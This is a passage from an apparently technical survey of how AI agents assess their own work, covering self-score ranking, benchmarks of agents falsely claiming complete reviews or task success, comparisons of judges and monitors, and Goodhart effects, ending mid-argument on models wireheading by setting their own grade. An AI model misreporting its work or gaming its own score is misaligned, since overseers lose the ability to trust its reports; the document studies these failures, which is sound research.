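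The ranking results in the experiment by Barkan and colleagues were more favourable. Four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off) ranked their attempts significantly more accurately after finishing than after the first step. The Sonnet models' rankings improved at first and then got worse. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, which separated those tasks from the rest, but their confidence on the other tasks slowly caught up. Several of the Sonnet models recovered when prompted to reflect on the submitted answer. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

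### How well self-scores rank attempts

Before agents became common, researchers had established that language models could judge their own limits to some extent. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. According to Kaddour and colleagues, this work found that models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. Barkan and colleagues cite a later comparison, on trivia and on interpreting hand-drawn pictures, in which models distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better.

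Some of this ability carries over to programming. In their simplest experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict whether they would succeed on 1,140 short Python tasks. The models made each prediction before attempting the task, with hidden reasoning switched off so that they could not solve it first. All the models were overconfident, but most ranked the tasks by their chance of success better than random guessing would. More capable Llama and GPT models did not rank the tasks better than less capable ones in the same family. More capable Claude models tended to, although most Claude models ranked the tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models.

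A ranking is no use, however, if the agent acts as though every attempt will succeed. Barkan and colleagues demonstrated this by offering models nine coding contracts in sequence. The model earned a dollar for each contract it completed and lost a dollar for each one it failed. The researchers chose tasks so that the model had an even chance of solving each one. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, as would declining them all, while perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The model could see earlier contracts and their results.

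GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. Its AUROC did not rise, so it made money by using the ranking it already had to decline the contracts it rated lowest. Every model continued to predict a success rate above 50 per cent after repeatedly failing half its tasks. The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so their losses came from errors in those probabilities.

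Most of these rankings compare attempts at different tasks, so they may reflect only task difficulty. In the SWE-bench Pro experiment, estimates made before the work ranked attempts at least as well as reviews of the finished patches did, even though the estimates couldn't reflect anything that went wrong in a particular attempt. The reviewers' modest AUROC values may therefore come more from judging how hard the tasks were than from recognizing faults in the patches.

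Suvarna and colleagues tested ranking within tasks directly. They collected 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each terminal task and had a model score each attempt separately from its transcript. They then kept the attempt with the highest score. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the chosen attempt passed:

| Who chose among the 32 attempts | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0 | 21.6 |
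| Qwen3.5-9B, scoring its own attempts | 54.2 | 35.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6 | 44.0 |
| Perfect choice | 85.0 | 56.2 |

Qwen3.5-9B gained 12 and 14 points on two benchmarks by choosing among its own attempts. Because every choice was between attempts at the same task, the gain can't come from telling easy tasks from hard ones. The model captured 28 per cent of the possible improvement on the first benchmark and 41 per cent on the second. When GLM-5.2 chose among the same attempts, it captured 53 and 65 per cent. It also captured more than half when it chose among its own attempts.

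These are some of the best results for self-scores in agent work, and the setting probably helps. A terminal transcript contains error messages, exit codes and test output, so a model can notice a failure without deducing it from the code. In the SWE-bench Pro experiment, by contrast, the reviewer saw only the patch and could not run it. Still, a gain averaged over many tasks can hide complete failures on some of them. On a task that involved registering a model with the MLflow software, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in one of 32 attempts but judged 31 of them successful. The attempt it chose passed 3 per cent of the time, the same rate as a random choice.

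Discrimination in these studies ranges from almost none, as with Gemini 3 Pro reviewing its patches, to enough to make choosing among drafts worthwhile. A model's discrimination can't be inferred from its overconfidence. Qwen3.5-9B was the most overconfident model in the terminal study and still chose usefully among its own attempts, while GPT-5.2-Codex lost most of its overconfidence during a task without ranking any better.

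### Reports of work that never happened

An agent can also misdescribe its work without being asked for a score. If the bug-repair agent says its patch probably works and the hidden tests fail, it has made a wrong judgement. If it says it read every file but opened only half of them, it has made a wrong report, even if the patch works. A reader can detect a wrong report from the transcript alone, but must check the outcome to detect a wrong judgement.

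Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built a test of such reports called OverclaimBench. It has five scenarios in which an agent must review a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service or a check of mathematical proofs. Each set fits within the amount of text the model can take in at once. A script examined the transcript to see which files the agent had read, and counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it had appeared. A language model then compared the agent's final message and report with the script's findings. Twelve models made 1,140 runs in all. The table shows the share of runs, in per cent, for five of them:

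| Model | Touched every file | Admitted a gap | Left the gap unmentioned | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| All twelve models | 32 | 13 | 19 | 36 |

The last column counts only false claims. Across all the models, 53 per cent of incomplete reviews claimed to be complete and another 27 per cent did not mention the gap, so 80 per cent were misleading. No model's rate of misleading reviews was below 59 per cent. Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim but usually did not mention what it had skipped, so a benchmark that counted only false claims would have scored it far too highly.

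Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files to test whether the gaps mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the defects, compared with 32 per cent for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77 per cent, but they had warned their readers. When an agent had read all the lines needed to identify a defect, it reported the defect 83 per cent of the time, so agents missed defects mostly because they hadn't read the necessary lines. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents made more reviews complete, but it didn't make agents more honest about the reviews that were still incomplete.

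These rates apply to long reviews that the researchers designed to be demanding, because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The researchers also developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models. The test does not examine intent, so a false report is not necessarily a deliberate lie.

Agents can report some facts about their own runs accurately. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.6 Sol how long a finished task had taken, its answers were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. When they removed timestamps and other clues from the transcript, the typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, so Sol's estimates depended on those clues. The file reviews also left evidence in the transcript, yet 95 per cent of Sol's incomplete reviews were misleading. This may be partly because checking a long list of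 files against a transcript takes more work than reading two timestamps.

In practice, false judgements and false reports often occur together. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified 235 inaccurate claims, 69 per cent of those it catalogued, as overstating the success of the task. In one case, an agent had to replace text boxes for entering domain names with drop-down lists. It changed one form, saw that the program built without errors and reported that all the changes were in place, but other controls on the same page still had text boxes. In another, an agent correctly reported that 225 tests had passed and said "Done", but it had sent its changes to the wrong branch, so they never reached the pull request it was supposed to update. The tests didn't check where the changes were sent.

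Estimates of how common overclaiming is also depend on who judges it. *K-Bench* (2026), a test built from real requests to scientific agents, had three model judges assess each of 1,602 runs. At least one judge found overclaiming in 54 per cent of the runs, but all three found it in only 13 per cent. OverclaimBench avoids some of this disagreement by using a script instead of a judge to establish which files the agent read.

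### How the environment changes the rate of false success

Many agents work on systems whose final state a program can check, such as a shop's database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent claims to have finished but the final state shows that it has not. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database holds no record of it. These cases count as false successes whether or not the agent had evidence of the failure, so the total includes both wrong judgements and wrong reports.

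Advani examined 9,876 runs of eight recent models on tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. Advani used text patterns to sort the closing messages of those failures into false successes, honest failures and ambiguous cases. The results matched human labels on 91.5 per cent of a sample of 200. False successes made up 45 per cent of the failures in airline tasks and 48 per cent in retail, but only 3 per cent in telecoms.

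Only in the telecoms tasks can both the simulated customer and the agent check the state of the system. A customer who can see that the phone still doesn't work may prevent the agent from closing the case with a false claim. But telecoms was the only domain of this kind and produced just 15 false successes, so other differences between the domains could explain the low rate. The rate also varied by model, with false success accounting for 13 per cent of GPT-5.2's failures and 79 per cent of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. Qwen3-Max-Thinking often reasoned that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

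A second benchmark, AppWorld, lets researchers count false successes without interpreting what agents write. Agents operate simulated email, payment and music apps, then record either success or failure in a database. Advani found that agents had recorded success in 75.8 per cent of 1,879 failed runs. This is close to a false acceptance rate as a developer would measure it, but it covers only two of the four agent designs in the data. The other two always recorded success when they finished, so their records could not distinguish successful runs from failed ones. The figure also leaves out runs that stopped without recording anything. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, were much older than those in the customer-service data.

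The rate of false success also varied within AppWorld. It was 94.5 per cent for failed tasks involving Spotify and 65.2 per cent for those involving Amazon, where the agent usually had to place an order or make a payment. It was also higher among failures on easy tasks (88 per cent) than among failures on the hardest (70 per cent). On the easy tasks, agents that falsely recorded success made an average of 23 calls to the apps, while those that reported failure made 37. In many of the false successes, the agent had read information from an app but changed nothing in it.

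## Choosing the judge and the evidence it can see

Agents often overrate their own work, so a developer may want someone or something else to judge it. The options below are ordered from least to most independent of the agent.

| Judge | What it offers | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent in the same session | Knows the whole history of the task | One more question |
| A fresh copy of the model | Has not read the author's reasoning | A new session that reads the work again |
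| A copy told to find faults | Looks for evidence against the work | A longer review |
| A different model | May have different blind spots | Access to a second model of similar ability |
| Executed tests | Show what the program does | Someone has to write the tests |
| A check on the state of the world | Measures the result itself | Building the measurement and waiting for results |

Suppose the bug-repair agent misreads an ambiguous sentence in the bug report and changes the wrong function. A copy of the same model may misread the sentence the same way and accept the repair. A different judge might catch the mistake. Now suppose the repair is correct but makes the program too slow for the customer's server, whose speed nobody has written down. Even a much better judge can't tell from the code that the repair is too slow. A developer therefore has to consider both which judge to use and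 what information it can see.

### The same session and a fresh copy

Grading in the same session takes less compute because the software can reuse its stored processing of the conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects accuracy by having models write patches for SWE-bench issues and rate them. The model gave its rating in the same response as the patch, in reply to a follow-up question, or in a new conversation in which a user presented the patch. A patch counted as working if it passed the benchmark's tests.

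Ratings from the new conversation separated working patches from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99. It fell to 0.92 for ratings from the follow-up question and 0.89 for those in the same response, mainly because the model gave broken patches higher ratings. Varying how long one model reasoned made no consistent difference. A developer could easily miss the problem by testing the judge on another model's code, where ratings from the follow-up question also reached 0.99.

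Fresh copies fell far short of 0.99 on SWE-bench Pro, so the gap between the formats is more informative than the figures themselves. The models in this experiment wrote each patch in a single step, so the effect may differ after a long session.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found a smaller benefit. Reviewers checked 30 pieces of code, technical writing and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Their reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of planted errors a reviewer finds with the share of its findings that are right. A fresh session scored 28.6 per cent and a single review in the original session 27.1 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. A repeated review in the original session scored 21.7 per cent, significantly worse than the fresh session. Asking the agent to review its work again in the same session is therefore a poor use of a second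 review. The test may also understate the value of a different judge, because the planted errors are not necessarily ones the author would overlook.

### Self-preference and real quality

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues compared models' ratings of news summaries, including their own, and found that models better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. This became a standard argument against letting a model judge itself. But a model may prefer its own summary because that summary is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore defines self-preference as the difference between a judge's scores for its own answers and independent reference judgements of the same answers.

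Even with a reliable reference, poor judgement can look like favouritism. A question is probably hard for a model that answered it wrongly, so the model may be poor at telling which of two answers is better. If it chooses at random, it will pick its own wrong answer half the time. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated favouritism from poor judgement by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. They counted a preference as bias only if the judge� chose its own inferior answer more often than the other model's.

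On open-ended requests, for example, the smallest Qwen2.5 model gave its own inferior answers an average vote of 49.8 per cent, but nothing remained after the researchers subtracted its votes for other models' inferior answers. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave its own inferior answers only 22.3 per cent, but 11.9 points remained after the same correction. Across reproductions of four earlier papers, uncertainty about hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6 per cent of the apparent self-preference, and about half the results lost statistical significance. The judges were mostly older models, such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o, so these proportions may not hold for current ones.

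Telling a judge who did the work can bias its scores. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task with no correct answer. When judges did not know who had made each selection, they no longer preferred their own and slightly favoured selections that were not theirs. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as someone else's lowered it, whoever had really made it. Khullar and colleagues found that telling judges who wrote insecure code hardly changed their ratings. The two tasks were very different, but hiding the author's name has no downside in either.

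Kaddour and colleagues tested whether self-preference could explain the overconfidence they had found on SWE-bench Pro. In a sample of 25, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74 per cent chance of success and Gemini 3 Pro's patches 51 per cent. Gemini gave its own patches 72 per cent and GPT's 91 per cent. Both judges rated GPT's patches higher. Those patches may have been better, since GPT solved more of the full set of tasks, and the comparison did not adjust for this. All four averages were too high, so having the models judge each other's work would not have removed the overconfidence.

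### Correcting errors without outside feedback

A model that can't recognise its mistakes will also struggle to correct them. Kaddour and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues, who asked models to revise their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. The revisions often made the results worse. This can happen even when a model changes its wrong answers more often than its right ones. Suppose it has 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and on review it changes 10 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. It loses eight right answers and gains at most six.

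Later work suggests that detecting errors is harder than correcting them. Khullar and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tsui and colleagues in which models corrected errors from an outside source but failed to correct identical errors in their own output. Presenting the work in a new session might help. Outside feedback, such as an error message or a failed test, can help further because it gives the model information it did not have when it wrote the answer.

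### A copy told to find faults

A developer can change the judge's instructions instead of the model. Kaddour and colleagues repeated their reviews of finished patches with a prompt that told the reviewing copy to look for bugs, unhandled cases and other ways the patch could fail before estimating its chance of success. The share of failed patches given a 70 per cent or higher chance of success fell from 72 to 45 per cent, and each model's overconfidence gap shrank by 13 to 15 points.

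If the prompt helps a reviewer recognise bad patches, though, it should lower the estimates for failures more than those for successes. The table shows the average reductions in percentage points:

| Model | Failed patches | Working patches | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 12 | 11 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 | 5 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
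| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 | 8 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt only shifted all the estimates down. It left the expected calibration error at 0.30, compared with 0.01 after rescaling. For Gemini and Claude, the prompt may have added information about which patches worked, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

One patch for OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, shows how the extra search can help. The patch had to make a new identifier appear in search results. An ordinary reviewer saw that it added the identifier to a list of fields and gave it an 85 per cent chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further, found that a later function would leave the identifier out, and gave the patch, which did fail, a 25 per cent chance. Bug-finding reviews cost an average of $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary ones.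 The extra expense may be worthwhile if it improves the reviewer's ranking, but not if it only lowers the estimates.

### A different model

A second model can catch errors that the original model tends to miss. In a later experiment with the same planted errors, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the material, with reviews by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models. A single review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than one by a fresh copy of Claude, but the two found partly different errors. One fresh Claude review plus one by another model found 56.7 per cent of the planted errors, compared with 42.7 per cent for two fresh Claude reviews.

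However, the combination did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 did, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a good reviewer rather than because it differed from the author. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no higher than Claude did when reviewing its own work. The records also have gaps. Song excluded one run of same-session reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files, and could not verify the remaining Claude reviews against raw output.

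The results on terminal tasks also support using a capable outside judge. GLM-5.2 was much better than Qwen3.5-9B at choosing among Qwen's attempts, though it was also the stronger model. Developers who want a judge that is independent as well as capable should probably avoid a larger model from the same family, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured related or similar models.

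Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Song cites a study of over 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025). On one set of benchmarks, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Larger, more accurate models made more similar errors. On SWE-bench Pro, Kaddour and colleagues found that the estimates three models made before the work fell on the same side of 50 per cent for 87 per cent of tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right. A unanimous panel can therefore be little more reliable than one overconfident judge.

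### Judges that trust confident wording

A judge that reads the transcript depends partly on the agent's own account of what happened. Advani tested how well five models could detect false success in the simulated customer-service tasks. Using five sets of instructions, the models judged whether tasks were complete. One set provided a checklist, and another removed the agent's closing message.

The judges' best AUROC for separating false successes from real ones was 0.64, and giving them the full task specification, including the expected actions, did not improve it. They could already see the records of the agent's actions, so missing information can't fully explain their errors. They scored transcripts that confidently claimed completion about 30 points more favourably than transcripts that admitted failure, regardless of the outcome.

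Simple text classifiers did better. They count words and word pairs, and learn which of these accompany false success by training on transcripts with known outcomes. On tasks outside their training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. One took about a millisecond per transcript, while a call to a judge took about four seconds.

Advani filtered only the false successes by the wording of their closing messages, which made the classifiers' task somewhat easier. Still, a classifier trained without the closing message was nearly as accurate. A larger weakness is that the classifiers learn vocabulary specific to one setting. When Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse, the average AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, the simplest classifier's AUROC recovered to between 0.79 and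 0.83.

Two of Advani's other comparisons exaggerate the judges' weakness. In one, each method flags a tenth of the transcripts for human review, and the classifier reportedly finds 72 per cent of the false successes while the best judge finds only 13 per cent. But the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7 per cent of the classifier's test data and nearly half of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of its transcripts would have found only about a fifth of the false successes in its data.

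In the other comparison, which uses AppWorld, the best judge scored 0.54 and a classifier 0.95 at separating false successes from failures that the agent had admitted. But Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, and the agent had failed in every case. A judge that correctly answered "no" with equal confidence each time would have scored 0.5. The customer-service AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.83 are therefore better evidence, and they support using a classifier to choose transcripts for people to check. The classifier shouldn't make the final decision, since half of the transcripts it flagged at the 10 per cent setting were false alarms.

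### Executed tests

Running the program lets the judge observe what the code does instead of forming an opinion about it. Tests usually take little compute to run, but they cover only the behaviour their author thought to check. If the bug-repair agent writes the tests itself, it may build any misreading of the bug report into them, and a repair based on the same misreading will then pass.

Tests that the agent can see are also a weaker check than hidden ones. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) cites SpecBench (2026), a set of long coding tasks on which agents passed more of the visible tests than the hidden ones, with a gap that grew steeply with task length. It also cites EvilGenie (2025), in which a model judge detected cheating on coding tasks so well that hidden tests added little. A judge can often recognise cheating by reading the code, for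 example when the agent has written in the expected answer, but it can't confirm by reading alone that a long program handles every case correctly.

### A check on the state of the world

For some tasks, neither the code nor a test shows whether the work succeeded. Park and Choi describe an agent that worked on a consumer web service for about six weeks and judged its own progress. It accepted all 57 work cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or did not grow. One uncontrolled case can't establish the cause, so they designed an experiment to vary only the judge and the feedback it returned.

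An agent edited a small sign-up website, including its landing page, marketing text and sign-up steps. Its goal was to increase conversions, the number of visitors who signed up. A separate program simulated the visitors and calculated each one's chance of signing up from four properties of the site: whether it had a clear sign-up button or link, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. The simulator reused the same random numbers in every cycle of a run, so a harmful change could not look like an improvement by luck.

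The agent had no network connection to the simulator and could not read its files. Before each run, the researchers confirmed that the agent could not fetch a secret string from the simulator. They searched the agent's output for that string after every cycle and never found it.

In each cycle, the agent proposed a change and a judge accepted or rejected it. Accepted changes stayed on the site, and the researchers undid rejected ones. They compared three judges:

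- The self-report judge accepted any change for which the agent had edited files and given a reason.
- A stronger model read the agent's summary, the complete files, the differences from the current site and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative changes that made the page larger.
- The outcome check accepted a change only if simulated conversions rose, and told the agent the result.

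Each judge controlled three runs of six cycles, for 54 cycles in all. The agent claimed an improvement every time, but 56 per cent of the changes brought none. The table gives averages over the three runs, which started from 33.3 conversions:

| | Self-report | Stronger model | Outcome check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes accepted | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Improvements rejected | 0% | 37.5% | 0% |
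| Best result during the run | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Final conversions | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

One self-report run shows how the losses accumulated. The agent's first three changes removed unnecessary steps and added a clear headline and sign-up button, raising conversions from 33 to 104. It then added comments about the site's popularity, an email box and a customer testimonial. All three sounded like standard marketing advice, but each reduced conversions, and the site finished at 91.

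The stronger model rejected many harmful changes, but it also made mistakes. It accepted a redesigned banner with a list of benefits, and conversions fell by 23 because the page had become too large. It rejected two rewrites that would have raised conversions by 15 and 16 because it suspected broken links. The model could work out the page size from the files, but not how strongly page size affected visitors. It also judged only 18 changes, too few to distinguish its accuracy from chance.

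Park and Choi then gave the same judges a task whose success criteria were visible. The site needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The stronger model now made no errors. In an earlier version of the experiment, which cut off part of the judge's input, 17 per cent of its acceptances on this task were wrong. Both results suggest that access to the relevant information mattered more than the model's reading skill. The self-report judge still accepted every change, though half of the changes brought the site no closer to meeting the criteria.

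Most of the outcome check's benefit seems to have come from keeping harmful changes off the site rather than from the figures it gave the agent. When Park and Choi withheld the figures and reported only whether a change had passed, the final average was 110.0. Three runs are too few to rule out a modest effect of the figures.

Several results follow from the experiment's design. The self-report judge's rule was, in practice, to accept every change, so the experiment does not show how well an agent would do if asked to assess each change carefully. The outcome check had a zero error rate by definition, because the simulator that made its decisions also determined which ones were right. For the same reason, its final score could never fall below its best.

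The evidence about the stronger model is more informative, but it comes from one agent, one judge and three runs per arrangement. The size of the stronger model's disadvantage also depends on the simulator. If testimonials had attracted simulated visitors, more of the agent's ideas would have worked and the judges that accepted them would have looked better. Park and Choi cite research on real website experiments in which about two-thirds of the ideas experts found plausible did not help, so some gap between plausibility and effect is realistic.

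Real measurements are also slower and noisier than the simulator. A rule that accepts a change only if conversions rise would sometimes reject a good change after an unlucky week, and would always reject maintenance work that leaves conversions unchanged. Each service also needs its own measurements. Park and Choi argue that this effort makes sense mainly for agents that run for a long time towards open-ended goals, but they did not measure it.

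An external metric can also mislead. In one cycle, the agent removed the email confirmation step for visitors. Conversions rose by seven, so the simulator counted the change as an improvement. The stronger model had rejected the change because it would add unverified sign-ups, and the experiment recorded that sensible objection as an error. A real business might prefer to count confirmed addresses or returning customers, though those figures take longer to collect.

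## Why optimising a self-score widens its gap from outcomes

A loop that keeps the highest-scored work keeps good work, but also work that the judge has overrated. This is a case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes overoptimisation as using a metric so heavily that further optimisation is useless or harmful.

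The harm from optimising a self-score depends on where the judge's errors come from. Random errors make the top-scoring output look better than it is, though it is usually still an improvement. If errors are concentrated in unusual work, optimising hard can give worse results than optimising mildly. If the agent can set the score itself, the score need not depend on the work.

### Random errors

Suppose the bug-repair agent writes 16 repairs for one bug and the developer ships the one with the highest self-score. Write the score as

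S = Q + E

where Q is the repair's quality relative to the agent's average and E is the error in the score. Let Q and E be independent and normally distributed (bell-shaped), each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 normal draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is about 2.50. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, and so they contribute equally to the winner's score, at 1.25 each.

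In general, if σ_Q and σ_E are the standard deviations of quality and error, and m is the expected highest of n standard normal draws, the winner has

expected quality = m σ_Q² / √(σ_Q² + σ_E²)

expected error = m σ_E² / √(σ_Q² + σ_E²)

The table applies these formulas with σ_Q = 1:

| Repairs to choose from | Quality (σ_E = 1) | Error (σ_E = 1) | Quality (σ_E = 2) | Error (σ_E = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
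| 4 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 1.84 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.79 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

Before selection, the agent's average error is zero, so it is not overconfident on average. It becomes overconfident about the repairs that ship because the developer picks the top score. Each extra repair to choose from widens the gap between score and quality, but also improves the quality of the repair that ships. With 16 repairs, an error-free score would have raised quality by 1.77. Noise makes the gain smaller but never reverses it.

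*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, calls this regressional Goodhart and describes it as the easiest form to overcome, by applying Bayes' rule. Here that means multiplying each score by 1/2 if σ_E is 1, or by 1/5 if σ_E is 2. The winner's discounted score is then right on average, but the repairs stay in the same order, so the developer still ships the same one.

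To compare how hard selection and training optimise, researchers usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the changed agent's outputs. It is zero if nothing has changed and about 1.84 for choosing the best of 16 drafts. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that, in a model with normally distributed quality, a divergence of K can raise expected quality by at most √(2K) standard deviations. For the best of 16, that limit is 1.92 standard deviations, slightly more than an error-free score achieves.

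The judge's information also limits the gain. In the same model, the judge learns what is good from M comparisons between pairs of answers, and the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. Aouad and colleagues tested this by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of true preferences and training much smaller models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. It implies that going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 41 per cent. An agent that grades itself has no such countable set of comparisons, so the formula can't be used to predict when selecting on its self-scores will stop helping. The reasoning should still apply, since selection can't favour a quality the judge has no information about.

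### Errors concentrated in unusual work

Now suppose the self-score equals the true quality for 99 per cent of repairs. The other 1 per cent are of average quality, but an unusual feature, perhaps a long and confident explanation, earns them a higher score than any ordinary repair. The developer ships the best ordinary repair only if none of the n candidates has the feature, so the winner's expected quality is 0.99ⁿ × m. This is 1.50 for 16 repairs, peaks at about 1.53 between 20 and 25, and falls to 0.92 for 100 and almost zero for 1,000.

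Ordinary testing could easily miss this. A developer who compared scores with outcomes on 50 randomly chosen repairs would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing no repair with the feature, and in that case would conclude that the score was perfect. *Embedded Agency* calls this kind of failure extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the agent out of the range where score and quality were correlated. Because the change can be sudden, it is harder to anticipate than the steady effect of random noise.

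If quality is normally distributed but error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, a very high score almost always reflects a large error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak Goodhart effect when errors are normally distributed. But if errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scores.

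Developers often penalise KL divergence during training to keep the model near its starting point, but this penalty can fail when the reward's error is heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t², so that one output in a trillion has an error above a million. A model that learned to produce such outputs a thousandth of the time would gain at least 1,000 points of average reward, at a divergence of only about 0.02. Its average quality would not change. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed error some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. With light-tailed error, loosening the penalty lets the best policies become arbitrarily useful. The reward models measured in the paper appeared to have light tails.

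A grade out of ten can be wrong by at most ten points, so the theorem matters more for rewards with no upper limit than for most self-scores. The 1 per cent example works on any scale, because a repair only has to score higher than the honest ones.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, supplied the best-known curves of this kind. A fixed "gold" reward model played the part of human judgement, and the researchers optimised against a proxy trained on its preferences. The gold score at first rose roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence, and later fell. For best-of-n selection they fitted

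gain in gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants estimated from the data. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. The proxies were separate reward models, so the constants say little about a model that grades itself.

Such a decline may occur when a judge rewards a feature that is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, so a judge may come to reward length. Optimisation then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

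A judge may also be consistently wrong in one direction. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a lineage, a line of descendants that inherit the same behaviour. Its members choose between two actions, and it grows fastest if they choose one of them 60 per cent of the time. The lineage starts at 40 per cent, generates variants of itself, and keeps the variant closest to the judge's target. By the paper's formula, a target of 55 per cent eventually removes about 94 per cent of the lineage's initial loss of growth, and progress then stops. A target of 85 per cent leaves the lineage with more than twice the loss it started with. In both cases, generating more variants gets the lineage to the wrong target sooner. The wider population can still recover, because it also contains a lineage that already behaves correctly and eventually outgrows the misdirected one. Recovery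 can be very slow if the target is only slightly wrong.

### When the agent sets its own grade

Gao, Schulman and Hilton warned that their curves might break down once models could manipulate the proxy. A model whose reward is its own grade needs little ability to do so. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) prove a simple lemma about this situation. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that future rewards are discounted by a factor γ < 1 per step. They also assume that one action is always available and always earns 1, while honest work earns at most r < 1 on average. The total discounted reward from that action is then higher than from honest work by at least 1 − r.

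The proof compares two totals. Taking the guaranteed reward at every step earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can earn more. Working honestly now earns at most r, and everything after it is worth at most γ/(1 − γ). The difference is therefore at least

1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r

With r = 0.6 and γ = 0.9, the totals are 10 and 9.6. The second total is for an agent that works honestly for only one step. An agent that always worked honestly would earn at most 6.

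Apply this to a model that writes an answer y to a question q, then a grade g between 0 and 1, and receives g as its reward. A grade of 1 is always available and earns the maximum even if the answer is nonsense. An honest grade averages at most r. The effect on training is visible in the gradient, which splits into two parts:

∇ log π(y, g | q) = ∇ log π(y | q) + ∇ log π(g | q, y)

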